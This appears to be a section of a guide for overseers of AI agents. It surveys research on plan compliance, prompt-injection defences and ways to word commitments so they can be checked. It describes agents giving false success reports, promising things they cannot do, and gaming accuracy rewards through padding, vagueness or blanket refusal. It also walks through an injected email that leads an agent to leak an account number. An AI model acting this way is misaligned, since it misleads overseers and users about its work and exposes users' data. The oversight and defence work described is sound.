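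Checking whether agents followed their plans is unreliable. Oota and colleagues compared their software's verdicts on 100 household runs with those of two people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the software's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. An overseer who penalizes every apparent breach would therefore penalize many runs that another reviewer would accept.

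Oota and colleagues also built software that enforces the plan by giving the agent its steps in the planned order. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on household tasks rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with the best enforcement method. But that method tries several plans and keeps the best result, so the extra attempts probably account for some of the gain.

A more useful comparison for a designer is between an enforced plan that can't change and one that the agent may revise after each step. Each cell gives the success rate with the fixed plan first.

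| Model | Household tasks | Software fixes | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 56% / 63% | 37% / 40% | 37% / 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55% / 66% | 30% / 24% | 36% / 32% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52% / 55% | 25% / 17% | 29% / 36% |

Revising the plan helped all three models with household tasks, where an agent often has to search for an object before it knows what to do next. On software fixes, two of the three did better with the fixed plan, which suggests that freedom to revise helps only if the model revises well.

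A plan that looks good may not work. On household tasks, the correlation between a language model's rating of a plan and the agent's success was never stronger than 0.18.

### When a plan makes an agent worse

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested what happens when the plan itself is poor. They examined 21,120 runs by four models, mostly on 497 real software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The other seven settings were:

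- no plan
- no reproduction phase
- no validation phase
- running the existing tests at the start and end
- a summary of the changes at the end
- patching before reproducing the bug
- the standard plan with a reminder every five steps.

The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it started in the right order, and the share of all the phases involved that belonged to the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63. The score doesn't measure how well the agent did each phase, so even a useless test counts as reproducing the bug.

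All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but a plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without being told to. When the plan omitted this phase and listed only the other three, they reproduced the bug less consistently and fixed fewer bugs than with no plan. An incomplete plan can therefore make an agent less likely to take a useful step that it would have taken on its own. DeepSeek-R1's results also fell sharply, but it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, so its results are weak evidence about planning.

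Adding a sensible phase to the plan could also hurt performance. When the plan began with running the existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 tended to get distracted by their output and by setting up the test environment, and it fixed fewer bugs. The change made little difference to GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already ran those tests unprompted. Reminders of the standard plan improved all four models' results.

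Even the standard plan sometimes hurt performance. In 31 cases, a model consistently fixed a bug only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues found that models following the plan had written faulty tests to reproduce such bugs, then kept changing the patch to pass those tests. Without the plan, models skipped the tests and wrote correct patches, though they may have remembered the fixes from training.

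Successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs for only two of the four models. GPT-5 mini, if anything, complied more on the bugs it failed to fix, because it skipped reproducing the easy ones. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a warning signal rather than training agents to maximize it.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

An agent can also fail to follow a plan because a step was never possible. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder to pay rent the next morning. The agents had either no tools, basic tools such as a clock, or the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff. A response failed if it promised something impossible, claimed the agent had done something it hadn't, or made a feasible promise without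 using the tool needed to keep it.

Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4%, mostly because it declined requests it couldn't fulfil, but it also judged its own responses. The 45.9% may be too high because the judge sometimes misclassified honest refusals as promises. Correcting for that alone would lower it to about 31.5%. The rate also depended on the type of request. About half the requests were written from templates, and on real voice-assistant commands the open models failed 26.2% of the time.

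The researchers tried three remedies on the open models. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do after replying | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

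None of these remedies reliably made the models use the scheduler. Rewriting a reply only removes the false promise, so the user still gets no reminder.

An overseer can catch impossible promises before approving a plan, because spotting them requires knowing only what tools the agent has and whether it will run again. If a plan includes watching a server overnight, for example, the overseer should check that something will restart the agent when the server fails.

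### Three departures from one plan

An agent may skip a step because it has become unnecessary, or it may silently drop a step that is still needed. To tell which happened, the overseer can check whether the log shows anything that removed the reason for the step, and whether the agent recorded the change at the time. GPT-5 mini may have had a good reason to skip reproducing an easy bug if the bug report already showed where the fault was. In the study by Felder and colleagues, by contrast, one agent planned to finish by checking its work against every requirement. It never did so, although nothing had made the check unnecessary.

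Suppose an online shop applies a coupon twice, and the overseer approves this plan:

1. Write a test that fails because of the bug.
2. Fix the calculation in `discount.py`, without editing any other program file.
3. Run the test for the bug and all the existing tests.

The table shows how a locked plan and a recorded plan would treat three possible departures.

| Departure | Locked plan | Recorded plan |
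|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an existing test that fails because of the bug, and uses it instead of writing one | Breach, although a second test would add nothing | Allowed, if the agent names the test and shows that it fails before the fix |
| The agent finds that `cart.py` has already applied the coupon, and asks to edit that file | Blocked, so the agent must stop or work around the fault in `discount.py` | The agent records what it found, and the overseer decides whether to allow the edit |
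| The agent runs only the test for the bug, then reports that all tests pass | Breach | Breach, because the agent recorded no change and made a false report |

Under the locked plan, all three departures count as violations, though only the last is misconduct. If the overseer penalized them all equally, the agent would learn to write redundant tests and patch the wrong file to stick to its plan. The recorded plan avoids this, but the overseer has to check the agent's reasons for departing from it, and a dishonest agent could claim that the existing tests were too slow to run.

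The overseer could record the first two steps and lock the third. What the agent learns during the repair may change how it should reproduce or fix the bug, but is unlikely to make the existing tests unnecessary.

The agent should have to record a reason before it departs from the plan. Otherwise, it can invent one afterwards. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent records its plan simply by describing it in a tool call, so the plan appears in the same log as the agent's actions. The agent could record changes to the plan in the same way.

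### Deciding when to change the plan

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a language model judge a procedure for evaluating a changed plan. The judge looks for the error or observation that prompted the change, then checks whether it justified a new plan and whether the new plan solves the problem. An overseer can follow the same procedure.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for a system in which a planner gives tasks to several agents, some of which may be malicious. The planner changes the plan only when a step fails. The failing agent must choose a reason from a fixed list, so it can't slip instructions into an explanation. The planner can then make only certain kinds of repair to the unfinished steps, and software checks the new plan against the permissions for the task.

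With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for an existing defence called ControlValve. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks, 64.3% compared with 54.3%. But an agent that falsely reports success never triggers these rules, and most of the successful attacks came through unchecked outputs. A fixed list can also omit details that the planner needs to make a good repair.

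Even a justified change disrupts the work of other people who rely on the plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, compares repairing a plan with writing a new one. In a four-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a failure at a random step means rechecking 2.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the steps are independent, only the failed step needs rechecking. Repair is best when the damage is small, but a new plan is better when it is extensive. If neither is worth the effort, the agent should stop or ask a person for help.

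Tewari's model also adds a penalty for every changed step, because someone may have to review it again. Suppose a repair would change two steps, while a new plan would change eight but save 12 minutes, after counting the time needed to write it. The new plan has six more changes to review, so the repair is better if each review takes more than two minutes. The model is theoretical, and an overseer would have to estimate these values.

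An overseer can avoid some changes to an agent's plan by not asking for the full plan too early. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorizing limited exploration first, then having the agent look for a plan that needs no further access. If the agent does need more, it has to make a separate request. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) provides some support for exploring first. After web agents explored a site and revised their plans once, the plans matched human ones less closely, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals.

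### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A fixed plan can also protect an agent from outsiders. An email or web page may contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent commits to its plan before it reads such text, software can block any action outside the plan. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner lists the planned actions. It sees only the user's request and the available tools, so a malicious email can't alter the list even if it influences the agent. Software then compares the agent's actions with the list.

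*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, then opens the email, which contains an instruction to visit a web address that includes the number. Visiting the address would send the number to the attacker. The agent's plan doesn't involve visiting web pages, so software can take away its web browsing tool as soon as the agent opens the email.

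Dongol proves that this works in general if the software removes every tool an injected instruction could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The attacker then learns no more from the messages it receives than it could have learned from an agent that ignored injected instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one tool call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of the agent's actions.

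This protection can also block legitimate actions, since an agent that loses its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read. Alice could approve the reply instead, but she should approve its exact text. If she only gives permission to send one email, an injected instruction could make the agent use that permission to send her private data to someone else, and her reply would never go out.

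An agent that fixes its plan in advance also can't do tasks in which the text it reads determines what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the example of adding a meeting to a calendar only if an email asks for one. The agent could ask a separate model without tools whether the email asks for a meeting, and accept only "yes" or "no". The email can then influence whether the agent adds a meeting, but can't give it a new instruction.

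Other tasks are more open-ended, such as doing whatever a caterer requests by email. *Trident* (2026) tests defences on 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend on untrusted text in some way. CaMeL, which writes its program before reading the text, completed only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, though no attack on it succeeded. The fixed program was one obstacle, but CaMeL's rules about untrusted data also blocked a harmless action in 574 runs, and in 377 runs CaMeL failed to extract the information it needed.

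Trident lets the plan change but never shows the text to the planner. A separate model reads the text and answers the planner's questions by choosing from fixed sets of options. The system can limit the total number of bits in these answers, since n bits can select among at most 2^n courses of action. Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but 3% to 5% succeeded when the user approved every request.

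The limit on information added little protection in these tests because the researchers set it too high. The answers alone used 19 to 26 bits in a typical run, enough to select among more than 500,000 courses of action. The protection came from hiding the text, restricting the agent's permissions and having the user review requests.

*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict which tools it might use next instead of fixing a whole plan. If the agent then chooses a tool it didn't predict, the system audits the action before allowing it. This suits tasks that unfold unpredictably, but the agent makes each prediction after reading earlier text, so an injection in that text could influence both the prediction and the action.

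No plan can protect a user who tells an agent to do whatever an email says, because an attacker's instructions in that email look just like the ones the user wants followed. The user has to judge each action as it comes up. On the few tasks of this kind, 14% to 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved every request.

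## Wording commitments so that vagueness does not satisfy them

An AI can keep a commitment by making it so vague that almost any action satisfies it. If an agent's plan is to "improve the checkout page where appropriate", even leaving the page alone fits the plan. Locking the plan or logging every action won't help, because there is no violation to find. A useful commitment has to rule something out, and the overseer can estimate how much it rules out before relying on it.

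### Measuring what a claim rules out

Suppose an AI predicts that a server will have "some downtime" next month. If the server went down at least once in 90% of past months, the overseer should expect that prediction to come true 90% of the time. A prediction of more than four hours of downtime might come true only 10% of the time.

A claim that fits a share p of the expected outcomes carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. The first prediction carries about 0.15 bits and the second about 3.3. The overseer should take p from past records or estimate it independently, because an AI that supplied p could understate it to make a safe claim look more informative.

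The choice of measurement can hide how little a claim rules out. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting re-posts on social media. A model can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a message will get at least ten re-posts, because very few messages do, but explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

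If 1% of messages reach ten re-posts, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time, and each answer carries about 0.01 bits of information. Under Hofman and colleagues' template, researchers fix the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines before they train a model, to keep them from later picking whichever measure makes the model look best.

Rewarding information alone would encourage wild claims. Suppose the AI earns a point per bit for a true claim and loses nothing for a false one. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of more than four hours of downtime, it earns 1.0 points on average by predicting this, compared with 0.15 for predicting "some downtime", which is almost certain.

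A better method is to have the AI state a probability, q, and compare it with the baseline, p. The AI scores log₂(q/p) if the claim is true and log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. As with the Brier score, the AI gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The last column of the table assumes that the AI's probability is right.

| Claim | Baseline | AI's probability | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
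|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some downtime | 90% | 99% | +0.14 | −3.32 | +0.10 |
| More than four hours | 10% | 30% | +1.58 | −0.36 | +0.22 |

An AI that repeats the baseline scores zero whatever happens. It gains only by knowing something that the baseline doesn't reflect.

### When people choose to be vague

Experiments with people show when speakers turn to vagueness and how well listeners cope with it. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010), pairs of players decided whether to contribute to a joint project whose value was low, medium or high. One player, the leader, knew the value, decided first, and sent the other player, the follower, a message about the value. At the medium value, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100, so the leader had a reason to hide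 that the value was medium.

In one version of the game, the leader had to name a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. Leaders could lie in both versions. The table shows the messages they sent when the actual value was medium.

| Leader's message | Only precise messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact truth | 28% | 28% |
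| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values, or blank | – | 40% |

Leaders used vague messages in place of lies, while the share telling the exact truth stayed the same. Banning vagueness might therefore produce more lies rather than more honesty. An overseer may still prefer a ban, because vague messages, unlike precise lies, often can't be checked later.

Vagueness was also a warning sign. When the value was high, leaders named it exactly 78% of the time, so a leader who avoided naming a value usually did not have a high one. Followers missed this warning. When the leader contributed, they contributed too after 79% of blank messages and 87% of messages claiming a high value, a difference that could be due to chance. They also contributed 74% of the time when the leader said the value was medium, compared with 33% when only precise messages were allowed. Having more kinds of message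 to interpret may have led followers to ignore them all.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested vagueness in a game where lying was impossible. The sender had a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. Some of the 158 participants played a version where the sender could name any range that contained the number. In the other version, the sender had to reveal the exact number or say nothing.

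Senders who could use ranges typically gave one from their own number up to 5, so a sender with a 2 would say "2 to 5". A naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5, while a receiver who understands the sender's motive guesses 2. Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of receivers as naive.

Requiring precision reduced the share of senders who revealed anything from 75% to 51.5%. It still helped naive receivers, because silence misled them less than a range did. If the sender with a 2 says nothing, a naive receiver guesses the overall average of 2.5 and is wrong by 0.5 instead of 1.5. Across all receivers, the improvement was not statistically significant over all rounds, but it was in the 70% of rounds in which senders followed the strategy theory predicts.

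In theory, vagueness shouldn't fool anyone. A sender with a 5, the best number, would say so, so anyone who doesn't has at most a 4. A sender with a 4 would then say so too, and so on down to the lowest number. An overseer can therefore assume the figure that is worst for the AI whenever the AI knows the exact figure but gives a range. This is fair when the AI reports the number of failed tests in a log it has just read, but not when it makes a forecast, because a range may be all it knows.

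Deversi and colleagues compare their precise version to the rule in most US courts that defendants may stay silent but must answer all relevant questions if they testify. An overseer can likewise let an AI say "I don't know" without letting it give a partial answer.

Economists disagree about why people are deliberately vague. Serra-Garcia and colleagues cite Lipman's argument that vagueness can't be the best choice under standard assumptions, so explaining it requires some limit on people's rationality. They also cite Blume and Board, who model vagueness as noise in communication and find that it can ease a conflict between the speaker and the listener.

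Speakers are sometimes vague for unselfish reasons. Agranov and Schotter found that a well-meaning announcer may do better by being vague when a group needs to coordinate and precise figures would reveal that some members gain more than others. But in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that senders who shared the receiver's interests disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages.

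These results apply only partly to current models. The models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues had a similar incentive to hide a number, but they usually exaggerated it by a fixed amount instead of giving a range. The lesson for overseers applies more fully, because overseers face the same task as the followers and receivers in these games. If they take a vague statement at face value, a model that learns to be vague will benefit.

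### What a detailed form can achieve

One remedy is a form with a separate question for each detail, which scientists have tried with preregistration. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 plans written in a nearly free format with 52 written on a form with 26 questions. They scored each plan on 29 choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data, such as when to stop collecting it.

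The scores ran from 0 to 3. For outliers (data points far from the rest), a plan got 0 if it didn't mention them, 1 if it left unclear either what counted as an outlier or what the researchers would do with one, and 2 if it specified both. To get 3, it also had to rule out every other method, for example by stating "we will only use" the method it described.

The median plan scored 0.57 in the free format and 0.81 on the form. The best plan scored only 1.47. The form helped most where it included a direct question. The score for explaining how the researchers would draw conclusions from their statistics rose from 0.17 to 1.08, and the score for handling missing data rose from 0.19 to 0.76. The form usually made little difference on topics it had no questions about.

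None of the 105 plans ruled out switching to a different main outcome. The researchers may have thought that naming one outcome excluded the others, but Bakker and colleagues note that switching is common in registered clinical trials. The form also let researchers promise a sample of "at least" a certain size, so they could check their results and keep collecting data until they liked the results.

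The plans were hard to interpret as well as incomplete. Two people read each plan independently, and they agreed on the number of hypotheses for only 14% of the plans. Such disagreement prevents readers from agreeing on whether the predictions came true.

The form may not fully explain the higher scores, because researchers chose which format to use and staff checked the plans on the form for completeness. The scoring was also stricter than many readers would be, since they would treat any registered plan as excluding alternatives.

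An AI can fill in a long form in seconds, so the usual objection that detailed plans take too much time doesn't apply. But it can just as quickly fill every box with text that commits it to nothing. Such a form would pass a check for completeness, so someone has to read each answer to see what it rules out.

### How accuracy scores reward saying less

Training can teach a model to say less of what the overseer needs. If training rewards a model for the share of its claims that are true, the model can raise that share by adding claims that are unlikely to be wrong instead of correcting doubtful ones.

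*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found signs that a model can satisfy a reward for accuracy without giving better answers. Rewarding only the share of true claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers. Adding a reward for detail increased the number of true claims but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model padded its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question. When the researchers rewarded relevance as well as truth, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and the model kept nearly all of its gain in accuracy.

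The relevance reward may not be enough to keep answers relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They kept the relevance reward but used only a tenth of the original training, and 36% of the biographies the model wrote still contained true claims that didn't answer the request. For all the methods that produced long answers, excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points.

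Another method had the opposite effect. Its training rewarded short answers to quiz questions, and when Amatya and colleagues asked the model for a longer text, it tended to reply with a single word. Padding and excessive brevity both protect a model from error without helping the person who asked. On the same tests, the five methods almost never improved significantly on the original model.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports less of this gaming when each part of an answer earns credit only if it is both correct and necessary. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to drop only its least certain details. When told to include only correct facts, the model produced answers with no unverified facts 23.6% of the time, while the comparison methods never did.

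Leaving out a doubtful detail is better than making the whole answer vague. A model with high confidence in the year but not the month should give just the year, instead of writing that something happened "around that period".

These experiments concern ordinary answers, not commitments. But the same incentive would apply to a model rewarded for each commitment it kept, and that model could also choose what to commit to.

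### Requiring one falsifiable claim at a time

Vague reasoning can also hide disagreement between models. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat. The first agent's explanation is that the drug stimulates one receptor, the second's is that it blocks a different receptor, and the third's is that it inhibits an enzyme. An overseer who counts votes sees full agreement, although at most one explanation can be right.

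Wang and Yang had groups of three agents answer medical questions, read each other's answers, and answer again. In the structured version, each step of an agent's reasoning had to contain a single claim that could be proved false and a named medical fact or guideline to support it. In the second round, each agent also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent. An agent that disagreed had to name a fact of its own.

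The researchers compared the reasoning of agents that chose the same answer. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 72B on 499 questions from ten areas of medicine. Similarity has a maximum of 1. The last column shows how often an agent's step contradicted the closest matching step from another agent.

| Debate | Similarity, before and after | Contradictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 → 0.77 | 14.4% → 5.4% |
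| Structured | 0.84 → 0.91 | 13.7% → 12.7% |

In ordinary debate, most contradictions disappeared, but the agents' reasoning became slightly less alike. Wang and Yang think the agents dropped the disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones. In structured debate, the agents' reasoning became more alike, while most contradictions stayed visible.

The researchers also examined the 50 correct answers from each system where the agents' reasoning matched least. The agents cited conflicting facts in 15 of the 50 answers from structured debate, but in only one of the 50 from ordinary debate. The researchers conclude that structured debate exposes contradictions that vague text would hide.

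The comparison of contradictions is less reliable than it looks, because no answer had a majority after 14% of the ordinary debates and the researchers had to leave those questions out. If all of those questions counted as full of contradictions, ordinary debate would no longer seem to reduce contradictions.

The similarity scores also need careful interpretation, because an agent that has to respond to another's claim will repeat some of its words. Removing the format's labels from the text reduced the effect by only 6% to 10%, but the borrowed words remained. A comparison with reasoning written by experts provides better evidence. Ordinary debate's coverage of the experts' main points was 8.6 percentage points lower than that of separate answers, and the structured format recovered 5.4 of those percentage points.

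The format did not improve accuracy, which fell by 2.4 percentage points on both sets of questions with Qwen and by 6 points on a 100-question test with Llama 3.3 70B. None of these drops was statistically significant, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a real drop. An overseer should therefore use structured claims to make reasoning easier to inspect, not to get better answers.

None of the agents in these debates was trying to deceive. A dishonest agent could follow the format by making precise, true claims and leaving out the one that matters. Linking each claim to a broader position makes this harder. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, one false claim was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The debater defending it had to argue consistently with the broader claim that such aircraft had never existed, so the opponent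 could attack either claim.

### Drafting a commitment

The evidence on forms and structured claims suggests a procedure that an overseer can follow before the AI starts work:

1. Name the quantity, the threshold, the date and the source that will settle any dispute.
2. List what would count as a breach, and decide what the AI must do if something comes up that the list doesn't cover.
3. Write about 20 test cases, half of them breaches. Include harmless rewordings and near misses.
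4. Have two people who didn't draft the commitment classify the cases separately. Rewrite any wording they disagree about and test it on new cases.
5. Estimate how many of the likely outcomes would satisfy the commitment. If nearly all of them would, make it more demanding.
6. State what the AI earns or loses by answering "I don't know".

Half of the test cases should be breaches, because this keeps the chance of two readers agreeing by luck low. If each reader labels half of the cases breaches at random, they will agree 50% of the time. If each labels only 10% as breaches at random, they will agree 82% of the time. So 85% agreement is fairly good in a balanced test, but barely better than chance when breaches are rare.

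The table applies the first two steps to an answer, a forecast and a step in a plan.

| Vague version | Rewritten version | Breach | Not a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new checkout page is generally reliable." | "All 1,200 saved test orders appear in the orders table within ten minutes of payment. I have not tested refunds." | The log shows a missing or late test order | A refund fails |
| "There is a real possibility of serious train delays this winter." | "There is a 70% chance that fewer than 90% of the operator's trains in January 2027 arrive within five minutes of schedule, according to its first published monthly figures." | The AI changes the probability or the source after the deadline | January's trains run on time |
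| "Make only minor changes to the customer database." | "Add one index to the `orders` table. Do not delete or rename any table or column, or change any stored value. If the task seems to require this, stop and ask." | The agent deletes an unused column | The agent picks a different name for the index |

The rewritten answer identifies what the AI hasn't tested, so nobody can later read it as a promise about refunds. In the original forecast, one reader might take "a real possibility" to mean 20% and another 80%, so its author could claim success whatever happened. The rewritten forecast gives a 70% chance, and events with that chance fail to happen three times in ten, so the overseer should score the forecast rather than treat a miss as a broken commitment.

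The plan step no longer depends on what "minor" means. The instruction to stop and ask also keeps the list of forbidden actions from forcing the agent into a bad workaround.

### Setting a price for "I don't know"

An AI can avoid every hard question if it loses nothing by saying "I don't know", but forbidding that answer forces it to guess. One method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced gives a model 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average by answering, which is more than the 1 point for declining only if p is above two-thirds.

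In general, if a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and declining earns A, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above (A + L)/(R + L). The overseer can decide how confident the model should be before it answers, then choose the points to match. Setting A to zero in this example would lower the threshold to one-third.

The right incentive doesn't guarantee that training will work. In some of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Those runs either used the learning rate in the published code or skipped an initial stage of training on examples.

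The overseer also has to report refusals separately. In one test, the published version of the same model declined most questions, and its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score excluded refusals. A model that could answer 2 of 100 questions correctly would show the same improvement just by declining 65 of the others. Declining was probably sensible for a model that could answer so few, but an overseer comparing the two scores would think it could answer nearly three times as many.

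### When precision goes too far

A strict form can push an honest system into claiming more than it knows. Suppose an AI has to report how many customers an outage affected, but some of the logs are missing. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the number is between 200 and 900. If the form accepts only one number, the AI might enter 500. If the true number turns out to be 640, the report will look mistaken even though the estimate was reasonable.

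The overseer can instead ask for an 80% range and score it by adding its width to ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The range from 200 to 900 scores 700. A falsely precise range from 450 to 550 misses the true number by 90, so it scores 100 + 10 × 90 = 1,000. A uselessly vague range from 0 to 5,000 scores 5,000. On average, an AI scores best by giving the range it actually believes, with a 10% chance that the number is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

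The form should also have space for assumptions, because models seldom state them unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that lack information needed to answer them. Of the 471 answers that models gave anyway, only 5.7% mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed, and about half of the answers were wrong.

Words such as "probably" didn't reliably show which answers were guesses. Across the study, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no such hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but answers without a hedge were still wrong 40% of the time. A separate box for "What I had to assume" gives the overseer stated assumptions to check.

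### Mistaking a new wording for a breach

An AI may restate a commitment in different words without changing its meaning. Wang and Yang found that in a few of the least similar pieces of reasoning from ordinary debate, the agents had only used different medical terms for the same thing. An overseer who compared the exact words would count these as disagreements.

Software can make the same mistake with numbers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues originally used a program that measured how informative a message was by reading the first number in it. The program read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, then treated both as values on the same scale. In one test, GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of the correct ranges to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program scored their informativeness at only 0.17 out of 1. The score rose to 0.54 after the researchers changed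 the program to recognize the different formats.

They note that the program's own calculations could not have revealed the problem. They added a second check that looked directly at the range stated in each message. An overseer can do something similar by reading a sample of the messages that the software classifies as vague or inconsistent.

Comparing a commitment's contents is safer than comparing its wording. If the quantity, threshold, date and source are recorded in separate fields, software can detect a change in any of them and ignore changes in the surrounding text. The reworded commitments among the test cases will show whether this works.

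Even a fairly good checker will mostly raise false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of an AI's statements break a commitment, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 statements it will flag 18 breaches and 49 harmless statements, so only about 27% of its flags will be correct. A person should read the flagged statements before the AI loses any reward. Otherwise, the AI may learn to repeat its original words exactly, even when a clearer explanation would help the overseer.
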